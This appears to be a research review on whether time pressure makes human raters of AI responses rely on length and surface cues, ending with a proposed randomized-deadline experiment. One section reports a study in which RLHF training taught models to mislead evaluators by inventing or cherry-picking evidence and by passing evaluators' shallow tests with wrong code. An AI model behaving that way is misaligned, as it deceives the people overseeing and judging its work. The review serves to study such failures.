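Revealing text with a mouse is slower than ordinary reading, and some people who tried out the website complained about this. Eye tracking avoids the problem. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, recorded the eye movements of 24 people in a laboratory as each compared 30 pairs of short responses, which averaged 58 words each. People read the responses one after the other, without a deadline. Their eyes didn't settle on about half of the words, so the blurred text probably isn't the only reason for the low coverage in the mouse experiment.

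Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, used webcams to track 59 online workers who questioned AI models about topics of their choice. In 695 of the tasks, the workers compared two responses side by side. They had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation, a minimum rather than a deadline. On average they concentrated on the early part of a response, especially when it was long, but individuals differed a great deal. Some read steadily to the end, some stopped partway and reread earlier parts, and some barely read the response.

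The workers usually spent more time on the response they preferred and read further into it. Models given only the text correctly predicted the workers' choices about 55% of the time, while a model that also used the reading records reached 64%. The reading records were more useful for prediction than the length of the responses, but length could still have had a substantial effect on the choices. If workers spend longer on long responses and pick them because they are long, reading time will predict their choices even though length is the cause.

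Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found what looks like the opposite: people spent more time per word on rejected responses. The difference was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. A response counted as rejected if raters of the original dataset had ranked it lower, regardless of what the 24 readers in this study thought of it. The two findings are compatible. For example, someone who reads a 70-word response at 0.5 seconds per word and a 50-word response at 0.6 seconds per word spends 35 seconds on the longer response and 30 on the shorter one, even though they read the shorter one more slowly.

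Long looks are hard to interpret even within a single response. In one example from de Langis and colleagues, the prompt asked for flavorings to mix into beef patties. A participant lingered over a claim that mayonnaise is "used as a weapon", then chose the response that contained it. Perhaps the participant found it funny, or thought the other response was worse. The reading record shows that they noticed the claim, but not how much weight they gave it or whether it counted for or against the response.

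### Why recorded time can't show the effect of a deadline

In de Langis and colleagues' experiment, slower ratings were slightly less reliable, although one might expect them to be better if less time makes ratings worse. Raters who disagreed with each other had spent 338 milliseconds per word, compared with 315 for raters who agreed. For an average pair of responses, that is roughly 92 seconds compared with 86.

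Close or confusing pairs take longer to judge and also produce more disagreement. That would be enough to explain why raters who disagreed took longer, so the difference doesn't show that raters would agree more if they hurried. Other signs of effort in the same data had no consistent link to disagreement. Going back to a part of the text was more common among raters who agreed, while moving back and forth between the two responses was more common among those who disagreed. Rereading can be a final check by someone who has nearly decided or a sign that someone can't decide.

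In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) found that people who took longer were more accurate, but only in one of their analyses. They had 2,784 people check ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. In that analysis, they sorted people into four groups by the time they took and adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and the version of the task. Slower people also overlooked fewer errors, but they changed more figures that had been right.

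Without these adjustments, the correlation between a person's time and accuracy was close to zero (below .04), possibly because some people leave a page open while they do something else. A few very long times can hide a real relationship in a simple correlation, but they have much less influence when researchers sort people into four groups. Adjusting for age and the other characteristics may also have made a difference.

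Beck and colleagues found a different pattern again when they compared tables of figures instead of people. Excluding two tables that almost everyone found difficult, people were slightly less accurate on the tables that took them longer. Some tables may be hard at any speed. People caught 82% of the errors that looked like a mistyped digit, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for reporting emissions.

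Here is an invented log of two raters judging the same two pairs of AI responses many times:

| | Easy pair | Hard pair |
|---|---|---|
| Careful rater | 60 seconds, 95% right | 180 seconds, 70% right |
| Quick rater | 30 seconds, 85% right | 90 seconds, 60% right |

Each rater is less accurate on the pair that takes longer, but the slower rater is more accurate on each pair, so time can seem to either hurt or help accuracy. A researcher who knows which rater judged which pair can separate these patterns, but still can't tell from the log how the careful rater would do on the hard pair with only 90 seconds. The quick rater gets 60% in that time, but with a method that fits into 90 seconds. The careful rater might find a shortcut and still get 68%, or might run out of time halfway through a calculation and have to guess.

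Statistical adjustment can't completely solve this problem. A rater who knows little about the subject of a particular pair may slow down and is also more likely to get it wrong. Adjusting for the rater's usual speed and the pair's usual difficulty wouldn't account for that.

A short time isn't a reliable sign of carelessness either. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared 60 pairs of AI-written stories. The median time per pair ranged from 108 seconds for the fastest student to 418 for the slowest. The researchers kept the fastest student's ratings, partly because this student was a professional reader and worked at a steady pace. An average pair had about 1,070 words, so even if the six judgments required for each pair took no time, the student would have had to read nearly 600 words a minute, which could be expert reading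 or skimming.

The researchers also found that leaving out this student changed the results by at most 1.9 percentage points, while leaving out some of the others changed them by up to 4.1. So the fast ratings didn't distort the totals. Those ratings could still have been careless, because the seven students agreed with one another only slightly more often than they would by chance, and there was no correct answer to check the ratings against.

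### Time limits in paid rating work

Most evidence about paid raters' deadlines comes from the workers themselves. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* relays a 2023 Bloomberg report that people who rated Google's chatbot Bard sometimes had as little as three minutes to submit a rating. One of their tasks included a user's question, an AI response and several sentences of evidence with their sources, so raters had to do some checking as well as reading in that time.

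More recent reports give fewer details about time. According to The Nation (2025), Google may rely on as many as 12,000 raters, spread across seven to ten contractors. The number isn't public, and this estimate comes from someone who works with the raters. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by a union and an advocacy group, lists time pressure among the problems of American data workers, along with unclear evaluation standards and inadequate training. The union campaigns for these workers, so it has a reason to emphasize bad conditions, but it is one of the few organizations that asks them about their work.

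In *digital boss*, a November post on a personal blog, Salomons (2026) describes doing online AI training work that included reviewing AI output. The tasks had timers, and the company calculated performance scores from the time each task took. If Salomons went over the limit, the system gave the task to someone else. Salomons had previously managed staff in government, where accuracy usually came before deadlines, and thought that strict time limits rewarded the wrong thing. This is one person's account, and Salomons doesn't say how long the limits were.

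A rater in Salomons' position faces both a deadline and a penalty for delay, which the gambling experiments tested separately. Finishing late means losing the task, and finishing slowly lowers the score even when the rating arrives in time. To avoid losing the whole task, a rater may submit an early guess.

Such a system also distorts the time records. When a task passes to someone else, the log may include only the time of the person who finished it. The slowest attempts then go unrecorded, and the work looks faster than it is.

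Researchers outside the companies can seldom check any of this. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that the available datasets usually contain the prompt, the responses and the choice, and often the time of day, but rarely how long a person had been working, what breaks they took or how much work they had.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write mainly about stress, but their argument also applies to haste. If raters are stressed at different times and it affects their ratings in different ways, the effects will largely cancel out over many ratings. They won't cancel out if thousands of raters work under the same timer and it pushes them all towards the same kind of response. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and proposes ways to test it, but reports no experiment with raters.

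### Evaluators with three or ten minutes

Time limits are also common in research on AI. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) write in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that human ratings typically come from people with limited time. Several of these researchers worked at Anthropic, an AI company that trains its models partly on such ratings. In their experiments, 35 people had three minutes to judge an AI's answer to a question about a long passage, and ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct.

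The researchers compared each AI model before and after training on a reward meant to imitate human approval. The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made people much worse at judging them:

| Task | Time limit | Wrong judgments before training | Wrong judgments after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on ratings of similar answers | 3 minutes | 42.9% | 58.5% |
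| Questions, reward based on Chatbot Arena votes | 3 minutes | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 10 minutes | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models had learned to make wrong answers more convincing, for instance by inventing evidence or choosing it selectively. They were small and are now well out of date, but the experiment is one of the few in which people evaluated AI output under a known time limit.

The time limits were the same before and after training, so a shortage of time can't by itself explain the increase in errors, though it may well have contributed. A passage had about 3,700 words (5,000 tokens). Reading all of it in three minutes would take more than 1,200 words a minute, so evaluators had to search for the relevant part or trust the AI's quotations. Giving half of them 30 minutes would have shown how much the time limit mattered.

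The AI also became misleading without hurried ratings. One of the rewards used to train it to answer questions came from judgments by people who had no time limit, and the AI trained on that reward misled the evaluators more than the one trained on Chatbot Arena votes did.

The programming task shows that a quick check can become a poor guide to quality. Evaluators could run the programs, and in a trial they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each one. The researchers therefore rewarded the AI for passing the two easiest tests available. After training, it wrote more programs that were wrong but passed the evaluators' tests. The evaluators were checking for correctness rather than judging by length or layout, but they used only the quickest and easiest checks.

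### A direct test with random deadlines

No known experiment has randomly assigned deadlines to people comparing AI responses, but a few are similar. Zhi and colleagues varied how long people had to study documents, but the task was to write an essay. Beck and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rastogi and others in which people relied more on an AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide. Friedman and colleagues recommend limiting or recording reading time in future studies of how length affects the detection of errors.

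A direct test would start with responses of known quality. For each prompt, researchers could take a correct response and plant an error in a copy of it. They would then make a padded copy of each, without adding information. This gives pairs in which the better response is longer, pairs in which the worse one is longer, and pairs that differ only in length or only in quality. Each rater would judge many pairs, each with a randomly chosen time limit, such as 30 seconds, two minutes or none.

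Randomly assigning deadlines solves the problem with recorded time. Easy and hard pairs would be equally likely to get a short deadline, and careful and careless raters would work under every deadline. Any systematic difference in results between deadlines would then be due to the deadlines.

The analysis could use the same kind of equation as a reward model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w_quality × q + w_length × l))

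Here q is A's lead in quality and l is its lead in length. One unit of quality might be one planted error, and one unit of length might be 100 words of padding. The following weights are invented:

| | Weight of quality | Weight of length | Better response chosen when the worse one is longer | Longer response chosen when quality is equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hurry | 1.2 | 0.4 | 69% | 60% |
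| Haste only adds noise | 0.6 | 0.2 | 60% | 55% |
| Haste shifts weight to length | 0.4 | 0.6 | 45% | 65% |

In the third column of percentages and weights taken together, each lead is one unit. The better response is one unit ahead on quality and one unit behind on length, so for unhurried raters the sum is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, which gives 69%.

 Halving both weights, as in the second row, has the same effect as doubling the randomness in people's choices.

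Both kinds of haste make raters worse at picking the better response, so a drop from 69% wouldn't be enough to tell them apart. Pairs of equal quality are more informative, because noise moves the rate of choosing the longer response towards 50%, from 60% to 55%, while a shift of weight raises it to 65%. With 400 independent comparisons, the standard error would be about 2.5 percentage points, so a ten-point difference would be easy to detect. A real study would need more comparisons, because choices by the same rater or about the same prompt are not independent.

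If raters picked the better response less than 50% of the time when the worse one was longer, that would also be evidence of something besides noise, because noise alone can lower their accuracy to 50% but not below it.

Haste might also make raters miss errors without making them care more about length. Suppose the weight of quality falls from 1.2 to 0.4 while the weight of length stays at 0.4. Raters would still choose the longer of two equally good responses 60% of the time, but they would choose a longer, worse response half the time. The experiment on political headlines found a milder version of this. Researchers should therefore report both weights, not just their ratio.

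Ordinary preference data can't replace this test because they mix ratings made under different conditions. If half of the ratings came from the unhurried raters in the table and half from raters who had shifted weight to length, the better response would win 57% of the pairs in which the worse one is longer. That is close to the 60% expected if all the raters were hurried and hurrying only added noise to their ratings.

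The effect of length is hard to test with deadlines because a padded response takes longer to read, which makes the same deadline tighter. Formatting is easier to test because researchers can add headings and bold text without changing a word. They could also vary confident tone by changing a few phrases. An experiment that included all three could show whether people in a hurry rely more on surface cues in general or only on those they can see without reading.

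The researchers would also have to decide how to handle comparisons that are unfinished when time runs out. Discarding them would remove mostly hard pairs and slow readers, which would bring back the problem random assignment was supposed to solve. Requiring a choice at the deadline avoids this, although some choices will be guesses.

Because people often skip the ends of responses, researchers could also put the same planted error in the first paragraph for some raters and in the last for others. If a short deadline made raters miss mainly the late errors, they would probably be running out of time to read. If it made them miss early errors just as often, they would more likely be reading too fast or not checking what they read. Blurring the text for some raters would help confirm this, but it also slows reading, so those raters would need longer deadlines.

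Pay could also change the results, because raters paid a flat rate per comparison might hurry even in the condition without a time limit. Paying half of the raters by the hour instead would show whether this happens. A bonus for accuracy might not work as a substitute, since the one Beck and colleagues offered to the most accurate tenth of their participants had no consistent effect.
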